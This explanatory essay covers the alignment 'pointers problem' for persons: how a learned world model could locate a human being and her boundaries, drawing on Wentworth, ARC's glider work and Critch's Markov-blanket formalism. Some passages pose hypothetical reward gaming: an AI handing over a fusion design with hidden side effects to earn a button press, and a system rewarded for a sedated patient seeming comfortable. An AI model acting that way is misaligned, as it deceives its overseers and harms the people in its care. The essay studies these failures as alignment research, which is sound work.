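# The Pointers Problem for Persons: Locating Human Beings and Their Boundaries Inside a Learned World Model

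## What the pointers problem is, and why persons are a case of it

The pointers problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. It concerns the things that people's wishes are about. A woman who wants her neighbour to be well has some idea of the neighbour, but an AI system meant to help her may represent the same street very differently. Before the system can do anything for the neighbour, something has to connect the woman's idea to the system's representation. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the problem its usual form in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), borrowing the name from earlier posts by his colleague Abram Demski.

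A *world model* is the internal model that a person or machine uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will cause. Some variables in such a model are observables, like the pixel values from a camera. Most are *latent variables*, which nobody observes directly but which the model uses to explain the observations. Intelligence is the usual example in statistics, since test scores are only evidence of it. Ordinary objects are latent too, and *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an introduction to Wentworth's later work, shows this with a ball. A toddler looking at a particular ball receives patches of colour and perhaps some pressure on her fingers. Her brain infers "this ball" from these sensations, even when she is holding it, and leaves out nearly everything about the ball's atoms.

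A model's *ontology* is the set of variables and kinds of thing it uses to describe the world. A chemist and a cook can both predict when a pan of sugar will brown, but the chemist uses molecules and temperatures while the cook uses colour and smell. A *pointer* is a specification that picks out one thing in the world, or the variable for it in some model, and keeps picking it out as circumstances change. The thing itself is the pointer's *referent*. A street address is a poor pointer to a person, because people move house.

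### Entropy and mutual information

Several of the formal proposals for locating persons depend on how much one variable reveals about another, and information theory measures this in bits. The *entropy* of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. A two-headed coin has 0 bits.

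*Mutual information* is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Suppose a friend reports the result of a hidden fair coin flip but gets it wrong one time in ten. The listener still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin.

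Now suppose there is a second friend who is just as unreliable, but whose mistakes are independent of the first friend's. The two reports agree 82 per cent of the time and share about 0.32 bits of mutual information. For someone who already knows how the coin landed, one report doesn't help in guessing the other, so the mutual information between the reports, given the coin, is zero. The coin is a latent variable for the listener, who never sees it, and it is the only reason the reports are correlated. A statistician would describe recognising a person in roughly the same way, with the person in place of the coin and the sight and sound of her in place of the reports.

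### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth starts with an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a country that seldom makes the news. Unless the pictures show it, she will rank that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. If a few pictures show mass graves and she ranks those low, the AI may learn only that she prefers genocides to be hidden from her.

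The obvious repair is to have the system go by what is actually happening instead of her impression of it. People do want this. Someone who hopes that a man missing for ten years is living happily wants him to be happy, whether or not she ever finds out. But "what is actually happening" has to be stated in some set of variables, and it is not clear which. A complete physical description can't be the right one, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Sense data can't be either, for the reason the pictures illustrate. People care about other people, trees, cars and so on, which are latent variables in their own world models.

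Wentworth makes this precise with a deliberately simple agent that stands in for a human being. The agent's world model is a causal graph, a network of variables X with arrows running from causes to effects. A utility function u(X) scores how good a state of affairs is, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility E[u(X)], the average of u weighted by the probabilities in the agent's own model. Nearly all the inputs to u are latent. The agent never computes some of them, because it expands a part of its model only when it needs that part to make a decision. A person can therefore value the happiness of a stranger she will never meet or think about. Her choices make no predictable difference to him, so she can compare her options without working out how he is, and nobody could learn from those choices how much she values his happiness.

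To serve this agent, an AI must therefore optimise a function whose inputs belong to somebody else's model. Those inputs may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, have each proposed how a system should proceed when reference fails in this way. Even where a referent exists, the evidence may not show what state it is in, as a smile does not show whether a person is happy. If the AI adopts the human's model, it takes on the human's mistakes, but if it relies on a better model of its own, the quantities the human cares about may not be defined there.

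Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures of worlds, does not solve this problem. People cannot foresee all the effects of an action, their models may be wrong about the effects they do foresee, and some actions are missing from their models. For example, a premodern thinker could hardly have judged genetic engineering.

The remaining question, in Wentworth's words, is "What do latent variables in my model “point to” in the real world?" He does not think it always has an answer, but he is fairly hopeful about trees. The tree is a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, an alien who examined one tree would learn something about the next, and none of this depends on a human way of looking at things. (His later theory of natural latents tries to state when such a variable must carry over from one model to another.) The argument shows only that a mismatch can happen.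 How often it happens is an empirical question, and two examples, ghosts and trees, are too few to answer it.

### A person as a latent variable

Suppose a carer looks after an old woman, Ana, in a room that an AI system monitors through a heat camera, a microphone and a pressure sensor under the mattress. The carer's model has a variable for Ana. It includes what the carer knows about her bad hip and her dislike of draughts, and remains the same variable when Ana goes down the hall for lunch or comes back in a different cardigan. The AI uses its model to predict sensor readings. That model might have variables for the load on the mattress, the warm shape nearest the window, the number of voices and the time since the door last opened, and it might predict the next hour of readings better than the carer could.

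Now the carer asks the system to keep Ana comfortable. The load on the mattress can't stand in for Ana, because her grandson sometimes sits on the bed. The warm shape nearest the window can't either, because it could be anyone sitting there. Some combination of variables, such as a certain pitch of voice and way of walking, may track her closely from day to day. The person variable is then a function of several variables in the AI's model. Or there may be no such combination, because the system never had to tell two old women apart to predict its sensor readings.

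A system could also have an excellent concept of human beings in general and still fail here. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) distinguishes categories from individuals, such as dogs in general from one beloved dog called Fido, and criticizes work on natural latents for reusing a few examples, such as a volume of gas, trees or the general category of dogs. For most purposes the category is what matters, but the carer's request is about one individual, and a system that kept a different old woman comfortable would not have met it.

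Wentworth thinks a very capable system could, in principle, do without the concept of persons altogether. In a separate discussion, a commenter asked him whether an extremely capable AI would at least have to know what people mean. He answered that one can imagine an AI that reasons about molecules or fields and loses no predictive power by not viewing certain chunks of matter as humans who mean things. The qualification "in principle" matters because no real system can track every molecule in a room. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treats a closely related problem in *Ontology identification*, expects a realistic system to use a map with several levels, on which an aeroplane has wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. Limited computing power is thus a reason to expect some fairly high-level variables, but it does not guarantee that one of them represents Ana. Wentworth himself considers the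 molecule case less pressing than the problem of how to point at a human concept inside an AI that does have it.

### Those who are cared about and those whose wishes count

Persons enter the problem in two roles, and Yudkowsky gives an example of each. His main example is a machine for making as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If its designers know nothing of nuclear physics, and the machine can consider only hypotheses in which atoms are the basic objects, then nothing in the real universe matches what the machine is supposed to count. A human engineer would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on. Yudkowsky knew of no formula that would make a machine do the same. He compares the machine to a person who learns that reality is only atoms and the void, and then can't see where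 there is room in it for love or for people. In this comparison, persons are the objects of concern. The concern attaches to the brain's built-in representation of other people, and a description in terms of atoms does not trigger it.

Persons are also the ones whose wishes count. A system that becomes unsure how to apply its goals could sensibly ask its programmers. But "programmer" is itself a term in the system's goals, and Yudkowsky points out that the same problem can arise with it. A system whose goals describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms may find only quantum fields, and so be unable to identify them. He does think programmers might be easier to locate than most things, because they can be described causally, as the agents who caused the AI's code to exist.

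The same person often has both roles, because many wishes refer to the person who has them. *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, gives an example in which Alice wants good food in her stomach and Bob wants to help. Bob must get food to Alice, which takes different actions from filling his own stomach, so he has to translate her goal from her point of view to his. Taylor compares the missing theory of this translation to the theory of relativity, which converts positions and velocities between frames of reference, and thinks a counterpart for meanings would be hard to work out. An AI would need to do the same translation. If Ana wants the window shut "because I'm cold", the system must identify her both as the person who has the wish and as the person whose temperature it should check.

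Some AI safety proposals begin by locating persons. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, runs a programme with roughly £50 million in British government funding, and part of his plan is to protect the boundaries of moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally), especially humans. In the written dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he agreed with the summary that locating the important boundaries in the world and then somehow protecting them would cover much of safety, though not all of it. Clean air and water, for instance, would need a separate specification. He wanted to formalise rules against harming people, against disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding them from cooperation. To prevent that exclusion, he suggested identifying the humans in a world model by their boundaries and then treating them as players in a cooperative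 game, even if the AI could predict them so well that it would more naturally model them as part of the environment.

The system cannot apply such rules until it knows where the people are. Davidad reasonably hopes that boundaries will help locate them, but he also accepted that plants, animals and perhaps nations have boundaries, so finding bounded things is not enough to identify the persons among them. His caution about surgery brings in the second role. A patient may consent to an operation that an overzealous protector of skin would stop. To allow it, the system has to find both the person who gave consent and the body being operated on, and establish that they are the same person.

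### Existence, finding and acting

Three questions are easy to confuse here. Does the AI's model contain any variable, or function of variables, that matches Ana? If it does, can the people who build or use the system find it? And can they make the system act on it? A dispute in the comments under Wentworth's post was largely about where one question ends and the next begins.

Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, objected that a generally intelligent AI would very likely understand what he meant by his English words, and even what a wiser version of himself would want them to refer to. Wentworth replied that this would not solve the pointers problem, because an AI can understand a phrase without being directed by it. In his example, an AI's training rewards it whenever he pushes a button, and he promises to push it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly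 what he means and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pushed the button.

Ngo thought this changed the subject. The post had asked which variables correspond to which, and he thought an English sentence picks those out. He proposed calling the separate problem of getting a system to care about them the motivation problem. Another commenter doubted that English would pick out the right variables. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might keep only what matters for efficient fusion and drop the safety features that a human takes for granted, much as successive theories in physics have used the word "gravity" for different things. Wentworth answered that even if the right variables exist, the builders must know which ones they are, or have some other way of pointing to them, before they can construct a training signal that refers to them.

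Ngo then described four aliens. One obeys any command it understands, one learns by reward and punishment, one would take on human values only through neurosurgery, and one only after millennia of selective breeding. He argued that a pointer good enough to make each of them do what we mean would be a sentence for one and a cluster of neurons for another, and "pointer" would become a name for a whole alignment scheme. Wentworth held that every case contains the same task of specifying the thing we want and nothing else. He described the pointers problem there as saying what one means well enough that the specification could be used, assuming that someone else has worked out how to get an AI to follow specifications.

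Ngo has the stronger argument about the wording of the original post, and language models have since strengthened his point. A later commenter observed that if you ask GPT-4 in a robot body for the butter, it passes the butter. A system that can answer the carer's questions about Ana presumably contains information about her. This largely answers whether a match exists and helps somewhat with finding it, but it doesn't solve the problem with the button. If the carer rewards the system whenever Ana seems comfortable, the reward depends on the carer's impression, and the system would receive as much reward when Ana is sedated and no longer complains as when she is comfortable.

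## Following one individual through a detailed physical model

A more direct way to tell a system which person is meant is to mark her once in the physical world and have a program follow her from then on. Earlier in 2020, Wentworth tried this with a plant in *Pointing to a Flower*. He imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a garden. A user draws a line around one flower at the start and gives no further help. At any later moment, the code should be able to list the particles inside that flower, put a box around it, or render a picture of it without the background. It may return an error once the flower has rotted away.

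In this setting, the code has access to everything and doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. The remaining problem is to identify which particles tomorrow make up the thing the user marked today. Wentworth considers six simple rules and finds a counterexample to each. The rules fail just as badly for a human being, such as Ana, the old woman the carer looks after.

| Rule | Where it fails for the flower | Where it fails for Ana |
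|---|---|---|
| The molecules inside the line at time zero | The flower replaces most of its molecules | She eats, drinks and breathes |
| Whatever is in the same place | The flower moves | She goes to lunch and her grandson sits on the bed |
| Whatever looks the same | The flower blooms or wilts, and others look like it | She loses weight, and her sister looks like her |
| An instance of a recurring pattern, found by clustering | There may be no other flowers | She may be the only human being in the simulation |
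| A connected region of high density | Someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water | She takes a bath |
| Cells with matching DNA, plus anything within a few microns | A technique that swells specimens for the microscope bursts the cells, and it is still the same flower; clones share their DNA | A swollen tissue sample is still hers, and an identical twin has her DNA |

Even where there are plenty of other human beings, clustering finds only the category.

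### The smallest summary

Wentworth's own answer builds on his post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. A high-level description keeps the information that matters far away and drops the rest. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points with a mass. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the voltages on the chip, because they affect anything more than a few microns away only through the numbers. What counts as "far away" may vary with the application.

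Let X be the variables inside some region, Y the variables far away, and Z the ones in between, whose noise wipes out most of the detail that leaves X. A summary f(X) is sufficient if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Someone who knows the summary can then predict distant things as well as someone who knows every molecule in X.

The region extends through time as well as space, so it is something like a tube that starts at the user's line. Many tubes start there, including one that follows the flower as it moves and one that stays over the original patch of soil. For both, the summary must include the flower's outline, which affects air currents, raindrops, insects and the image in an onlooker's eye. As long as the tube encloses the flower, hardly any detail about the positions of the cells inside the flower gets out. But if the flower leaves the tube, it becomes one of the far-away things. Because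 its cells are still arranged much as they were at time zero, the summary then has to include the whole arrangement.

Wentworth therefore chooses the region whose summary f(X) is locally smallest, meaning that any slight change to the region would make the summary larger. He adds the region's complexity to the quantity he minimizes, because otherwise someone could shrink the summary by drawing an absurdly complicated region that follows every particle the flower ever touched.

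Suppose a pattern has 20 bits of internal structure, 3 of them visible from outside, and keeps all 20 as it moves from one spot to another. A region that follows the pattern needs a 3-bit summary, while a region that stays put needs 20 bits, because the pattern's later state is then outside the region and its earlier state predicts every bit of that later state. Suppose also that describing the moving region takes 5 bits and describing the fixed one takes none.

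| Region | Summary | Description | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pattern | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Follows it but loses a corner holding 4 hidden bits | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Stays put | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Chases every particle that touched the pattern | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The fixed region would score better only if the moving one took more than 17 bits to describe. This description penalty is a much bigger problem for simple objects than for people, even though people move around for decades. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so at 10 bits a second a lifetime's path would take 25 billion bits to describe. But a human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, and if only one in a hundred held a single bit of lasting detail, a region that didn't follow the person would lose a trillion bits.

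### Hidden detail, leaks and determinism

People recognise a flower without knowing where its cells are. Wentworth replies that they don't need to know, as long as their model gives the flower some fine structure, known or not, that stays roughly the same from one day to the next. He expects the veins of the flower outside his apartment to branch today as they did yesterday, though he has never looked. The carer presumably assumes the same about Ana's blood vessels. On this view, f(X) contains what one can learn about a thing without cutting it open or using a microscope.

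But fine detail does sometimes escape. Wentworth considers microwaves that carry information about the flower's interior across any physical surface drawn around it. He answers that the region is a set of variables and need not be a shape in space, so the microwaves can count as "nearby". The information they carry soon disappears into noise unless someone has set up an instrument to detect them. A reader of the earlier post raised a harder example from computing, the "row hammer" attack, in which electrical details that programmers normally ignore interfere with a computer's memory. Hospitals have many instruments that record fine physical detail. After a scan, a disk down the corridor also holds information about some of Ana's internal anatomy, and the summary has to include it. The summary is still far smaller than it would be for a region that no longer contains her at all.

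Perfect determinism worried Wentworth more. His argument relies on mutual information between the flower now and the flower later, which requires some uncertainty. That uncertainty could come from quantum noise, random starting conditions, or an observer's incomplete knowledge. He found the last answer good enough for many purposes but not fully satisfying, since a superintelligence that knew the position of every molecule should still be able to use the concept of a flower. He therefore fell back on causation. In a deterministic world, f(X) must also contain whatever one needs to predict distant variables after an intervention. He suggested that chaos would make small interventions look like noise, and admitted that this was "very hand-wavy".

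*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) treats the deterministic case more rigorously for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. Doubrovinski considers every possible replacement for the contents of a region, keeps everything else fixed, and examines how a later region responds. The later region counts as a continuation of the earlier one if it meets two conditions. First, for at least three quarters of the replacements, its contents must determine, to within a few bits, which replacement was made. Second, a short program must be able to locate it from the rule, the surroundings and the position of the original region. The second condition serves the same purpose as Wentworth's penalty on complicated regions. The test can distinguish two exact copies, because a change to one alters its own future and need not affect the other.

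Doubrovinski also proves that if an object is simple, requiring its contents to change by only a few bits per step hardly constrains where it is, and one can trace a "continuous" history straight through empty space. If the object is too complex to compress, such a history can reach empty space only after many steps, because the object's information can be lost only a few bits at a time. This supports Wentworth's reliance on fine structure, at least for things with as much of it as a human body, but it does not show that his own criterion works. Wentworth had no running test in 2020, and he proposed trying the criterion on a wave, which also moves, changes shape and replaces its particles, but takes much less computation to simulate.

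### Petals, air and recurring patterns

Several readers of *Pointing to a Flower* doubted that the rule would pick out the right object. One asked how the program would know that the user didn't mean a petal, since a petal is an object too. Wentworth agreed that a region following one petal should also be a local minimum, but it doesn't match the line that the user drew at time zero. Biologists have reached a similar position about individuals inside other individuals. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) defines individuals as groupings that, unlike spurious ones, carry information from the past into the future, and it allows individuals to be nested.

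The same reader noted that people can also refer to "this cubic meter of air". Wentworth replied that this isn't an object in the relevant sense, because there is no natural answer to where it is five minutes later. It could be the same volume of space, the same molecules, or a volume that has drifted with the wind. The north half of a flower is similar. The seat of a one-piece plastic chair may be trackable only by its position on the chair, which is an object. A human lap is an even better example, since it vanishes when the person stands up. Wentworth concluded that if most arbitrary regions are not candidates, the user's line can be a little off, and the code can correct it by moving to the nearest local minimum.

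His reply to another example weakens that conclusion. The reader suggested the flower minus one particular cell, and Wentworth accepted it as a well-defined object that a human being could track if asked. If so, an enormous number of local minima lie very close to the flower, and a boundary drawn slightly carelessly may be nearest to one the user didn't have in mind. This makes no practical difference for a single cell, but it matters more when the part is an organ or an implant.

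Another reader thought that people probably understand a flower as an instance of a recurring pattern, found by clustering, and can combine known patterns, so that we would recognise a rubber wine glass at first sight. He doubted that a totally different method could reliably give the same answers. Wentworth replied that his method is not so different. He argued that we believe a flower's unseen structure lasts because something like clustering has led us to infer hidden causes behind what we see. His criterion looks for those causes directly, so it depends less on what one observer happened to see. The two agreed that some concepts fall outside the criterion because no lasting low-level structure lies behind them. The reader's examples included "emotion", "grammar" and "running".

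A third critic thought image recognition had nearly solved the whole problem. Commercial systems can identify faces they were never trained on, and tracking systems that use movement history don't confuse twins. This is a fair point about cameras in a care home. Wentworth answered that his criterion would still apply if the simulation's physics changed from classical to quantum, and he didn't expect an image classifier to work after that change.

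### From flowers to people

Wentworth did not apply the criterion to human beings. Its implications for them have to be inferred from its wording, and there is no simulation to check the inferences against.

Growth is not much of a problem, even though a girl of three and the woman she becomes have little fine structure in common. The region includes every moment from time zero onwards, so if it lost her when she was thirty, it would contain her body at twenty-nine and exclude the very similar body at thirty-one. The summary would then have to describe that body in detail, and losing her at any other age would require just as much detail. Her structure can change completely over a lifetime, as long as each day's structure predicts the next day's well. Food isn't a problem either. Her lunch is outside the region at noon and inside it an hour later, but digestion destroys the lunch's structure,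 so there is little detail to summarise.

Suppose Ana receives a metal hip some time after the carer draws the line. Metal keeps its structure, so the hip in her body matches, down to the grain, the hip that was in the hospital's storeroom the week before. The storeroom is outside the region, so if the region includes the hip, the summary has to include all that detail. If the region leaves the hip out, the summary includes only the information that metal and bone carry about each other where they meet. The smaller summary therefore probably belongs to Ana without her hip, and by the same reasoning a transplanted kidney would still belong to the donor. But if the operation came before the carer drew the line, the hip or kidney would be inside it from the start and would count as hers. Most people would not accept that whose kidney it is depends on when somebody drew a line.

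There may be two ways to draw a person's boundary, one that includes gut bacteria and one that excludes them. The bacteria pass their genomes on to descendants, many of which leave the body, so a region that includes them needs a summary of genomes that are also found in sewers. A region that excludes them has a very complicated inner surface, which takes many bits to describe. Either region would do for keeping Ana comfortable, but the choice determines whether a course of antibiotics breaks a rule against damaging anything inside a person's boundary.

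The DNA rule cannot tell identical twins apart. The criterion can use their blood vessels and synapses, which in each twin predict only her own later ones, but the shared genome still causes a problem. It is fine detail that survives noise, and it reached both twins from the same fertilised egg without having to cross the space between them. Suppose two of the earlier 20-bit patterns share 10 of their hidden bits. Following one then takes a 13-bit summary and a 5-bit description, 18 bits in all, which is still better than the 20 bits for staying put. A region that follows both patterns from the start needs only their 6 visible bits and a 10-bit description, 16 in all, so with these numbers the pair is a better object than either twin. The criterion still gives the right answer because the user's line around one twin at time zero excludes the pair. A program searching for people without such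 a line could not rely on this exclusion.

The criterion does worst on a fresh corpse. In the first hours after Ana's death, nearly all of the structure it relies on is still there, so the code would go on reporting her position. Wentworth ends the flower's region when the flower has rotted away, and by that rule embalming would extend Ana's region by years. He also counts it in the criterion's favour that a flower swollen for the microscope, with its cells burst, is still the same flower, but a preserved brain on a laboratory bench would pass the same test.

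The criterion therefore follows a body, even when that body is dead. Philosophers disagree about how much of a fault this is. *Personal Identity and the Self* credits Locke with popularising "person" as a word for a being with a reflective perspective on its own mind, and in that sense the criterion doesn't track persons at all. Animalists deny that we are fundamentally and essentially persons, as Gottlieb (2021) explains in *Persistence Without Personhood*, so following the living animal might suit them, but it is hard to see why they would want to follow the corpse. The exchange about clustering suggests that the criterion may fail because being alive and having a mind are things a body does, more like running than like being a flower.

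Some of the missing information may be in the summary, f(X). While Ana is alive, f(X) has to include whatever helps predict her side of a conversation and her neighbours' later memories of it. When she dies, the region continues smoothly but the summary changes abruptly. One could use the criterion to find the body and then examine the summary for signs of a living person, though someone would still have to decide which signs count.

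### Pointing to a common cause

Another way of pointing at a moving thing starts from those signs. *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, uses the Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square down and to the right every four steps. In the paper's example, scientists who don't know the automaton's rules have two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. By chance, the first would fire and the second follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but this happens on 0.01 per cent. The scientists guess that something travels between the sensors. They train a model to predict the readings, then search the model for the reason the two sensors are correlated.

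The reason is that the five cells of a glider appear and nothing gets in the way. A new pair of readings counts as coming from a glider if both things happened. ARC says that gliders stand in for safe and happy humans, whom a system must distinguish from sensor tampering. For Ana, the correlated observations would be her face, her voice, her walk and her answers to questions, and the pointer would pick out their usual cause. A corpse wouldn't qualify, since it doesn't walk or answer questions. A good recording might produce some of the same observations, but not for the usual reason.

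This method has trouble with interruptions. If a glider hits debris and a new glider forms nearby and reaches the second sensor, ARC expects the method not to count this as a glider, which seems right. The method probably also wouldn't count a glider that starts to fall apart until a second collision happens to restore it. That case seems uncomfortably similar to a patient whose heart stops and who is then resuscitated. But ARC hopes the method would still count a glider that arrived only because some machinery cleared its path, which is roughly the situation of someone on life support.

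Gliders with unusual origins are a more serious difficulty. The explanation found in training includes how gliders normally arise, so the method would flag a glider produced in a new way as an anomaly. A detector of people with the same fault, trained on data from before 1978, might have rejected the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. ARC proposed fixing this by pointing to the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider itself and not the events that produced it. ARC described the idea only informally and was not sure it would work.

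## Defining a person's boundary by statistical independence

A system could identify Ana as the common cause behind a certain face and voice without knowing whether her hearing aid is part of her. A rule against interfering with a person's insides needs a definition of what counts as inside, and several researchers have tried to define that boundary by statistical independence. For example, the weather affects Ana's mood only through what she sees, hears and feels on her skin. Someone who already knew all of that in detail could not guess her mood any better after reading a weather report.

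Variables that separate two things in this way form a *Markov blanket*. If V is what is inside, E is what is outside and B is the blanket, the condition is

p(V, E | B) = p(V | B) × p(E | B)

which is the same as I(V;E|B) = 0. For someone who knows B, V and E carry no information about each other. The hidden coin in the example of the two unreliable friends is a blanket between their reports.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for causal graphs, where the blanket around a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose a bell rings if Ana presses a button or if a wire comes loose. If the bell is ringing and the carer finds a loose wire, Ana is less likely to have pressed the button. The wire is no evidence about Ana until the carer knows about the bell, so a blanket that contains the bell must also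 contain its other cause, the loose wire.

Memory causes more trouble, because anyone who remembers anything will fail a test that requires the blanket to make their insides independent of their surroundings at a single instant. For example, Ana remembers that it rained this morning, and the garden is still wet at three in the afternoon. Her memory and the wet garden are correlated, and nothing on the surface of her body at that moment accounts for the correlation.

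### Inside, outside, senses and actions

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch gives a definition that avoids the problem with memory. It is meant to cover the boundary of any living system, from a cell to humanity as a whole. Critch represents the world as a series of complete states, each depending only on the one before, and divides every state into four parts.

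| Symbol | Critch's term | For Ana |
|---|---|---|
| V | Viscera, the inside | Her organs, her memories, her feeling of cold |
| P | Passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls | The temperature of her skin, the light on her retinas |
| A | Active boundary, which the viscera mostly control | Her speech, the movements of her hands |
| E | Environment | The window, the carer, the weather |

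Everything in the world must belong to exactly one of the four parts, but the parts needn't be separate regions of space. If the window is open, Ana's skin cools, she feels cold, she asks for the window to be shut, and the carer shuts it. Influence passes from E to P, to V, to A and back to E. A perfect boundary would rule out shortcuts, such as the weather changing her mood without affecting her senses, or the carer learning what she wants without her doing anything.

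Critch measures the shortcuts with two quantities:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

*Infiltration* measures how much knowing the state of the environment, Eₜ, improves predictions of Ana's insides and actions one step later, for an observer who already knows the complete state of her insides, senses and actions at time t (the terms after the bar). *Exfiltration* measures how much knowing Ana's insides improves predictions of her senses and surroundings one step later, for an observer who already knows the environment and the boundary. The symbol φ stands for a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, without which mutual information is undefined. Agg combines the results for different times into one number, for example by taking their average or maximum.

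Memory is no longer a problem, because the observer already knows Vₜ. The wet garden may match Ana's memory of the rain, but it doesn't help predict what she will remember a moment from now.

The length of a time step matters a good deal, though. Critch suggests that a later version could include the time resolution as a parameter, but he doesn't think it crucial. Suppose each step lasts an hour. At noon the carer knows that there is fish for lunch, at half past twelve she tells Ana, and at one o'clock Ana knows it too. The carer's knowledge at noon helps to predict Ana's at one, even though the news hadn't reached Ana's senses at noon. Under the formula, an ordinary conversation therefore counts as infiltration. The steps have to be short enough that anything Ana hears appears in her senses at least one step before it changes what she knows.

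Scott Garrabrant, whose work on a related formalism Critch cites, liked the definition but doubted that every boundary divides into active and passive parts. Some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. When the carer lifts Ana's arm to help her into a cardigan and Ana lifts it too, the movement is partly an action and partly something that happens to her. Critch proposed using the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing credit for a joint result, to assign each feature to whichever side controls it more. Garrabrant accepted that this would produce a division but wasn't convinced it would be a natural one.

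### Setting a tolerance in bits

No real person has a perfect boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's definition, gives the examples of airborne viruses, which affect people in ways they can't control, and brain waves, which spread outside the head. So Critch asks only for an approximate blanket. Someone then has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, and small numbers of bits can be misleading.

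Suppose a stranger flips a fair coin at every step. One time in ten, the result directly sets some two-valued state inside Ana's head, bypassing her senses. The rest of the time the state is random. The coin and the state agree whenever the coin is in control, which is 10 per cent of the time, and by luck in half of the other 90 per cent. They agree 55 per cent of the time in all. The leak is

1 − H(0.55) ≈ 1 − 0.993 = 0.007 bits

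where H(0.55) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time. A tolerance of a hundredth of a bit sounds strict, but it would allow the stranger to control this part of Ana's mind nearly 12 per cent of the time. When control is weak, the leak shrinks with its square. A stranger who took over one time in a hundred would leak only 0.00007 bits.

The figure also depends on what else is going on, even if the stranger takes over exactly as often.

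| Situation, with the coin in control one time in ten | Leak in bits |
|---|---|
| The state is otherwise random, and pure chance decides when the coin takes over | 0.007 |
| The state otherwise follows a plan Ana already had | 0.052 |
| The state is otherwise random, and a switch outside Ana decides when the coin takes over | 0.1 |

In the second case, the observer knows Ana's plan, so a departure from it stands out. In the third, the switch is part of the environment, and an observer who can see it knows exactly when the coin will determine the state. The leak is therefore one bit a tenth of the time. If the model left out the switch, the measured leak would be about fourteen times smaller for the same interference.

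Rare events add very little mutual information, even when they are fatal. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that something outside will kill Ana at the next step, that risk can add at most about 0.00002 bits, far less than the coin. A tolerance that permitted the coin would also permit small risks of death. Taking the maximum over time instead of the average doesn't solve this, since mutual information is an average over all the histories in φ. One could measure the effect of each possible intervention separately, or weight changes by how much they matter, but the weights would have to come from outside information theory.

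The choice of φ causes a related problem. A researcher who considered applying Critch's formulas to Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life, noticed that if the histories contain only one pattern drifting through empty space, many wrong ways of dividing the world will also have low leakage. Ruling them out requires histories in which things hit the pattern. But there is no obvious list of hazards to include, and he concluded that one should start from the world's causal mechanisms and ask which situations they can produce. For a person, the histories would presumably have to include at least colds, falls and arguments.

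### Leaks, harms and decisions

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human being's Markov blanket. This definition would be convenient for anyone who, like davidad, wants AI systems to respect boundaries, but infiltration and harm often don't coincide. One commenter objected that it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can reach you only by the ordinary route. If a swindler talks Ana out of her savings, infiltration is zero because every word goes through her ears. A painkiller she asked for counts as infiltration if it enters her blood through a needle and her senses give no sign of what is in the syringe.

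Critch has a partial answer to the case of the needle. His full definition of a living system requires the boundary and viscera to carry out a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement going. He represents this process by a decision rule r, which takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The environment is not an input to the rule, so the rule can describe the system perfectly only if there is no infiltration. In Critch's example of a harmless crossing, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. The DNA crosses Bailey's boundary, but Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and Bailey opens up in accordance with it. Ana's decision to have the injection likewise distinguishes it from an assault. However, the swindler's victim also decides to hand over the money, and the definition does not specify when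 persuasion has damaged the decision-making process.

As stated in words, the requirement about decisions also excludes the fresh corpse that Wentworth's flower criterion goes on tracking, since a corpse makes no decisions and doesn't maintain itself. The mathematical version is more permissive. It requires only a rule that predicts the system well over some period, and Critch leaves open which rules to allow. The rule "stay as you are" predicts an embalmed body very well. Excluding the corpse would require allowing only rules that count as deciding, but what counts as deciding is much of what the definition was supposed to explain.

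### A person who might turn left or right

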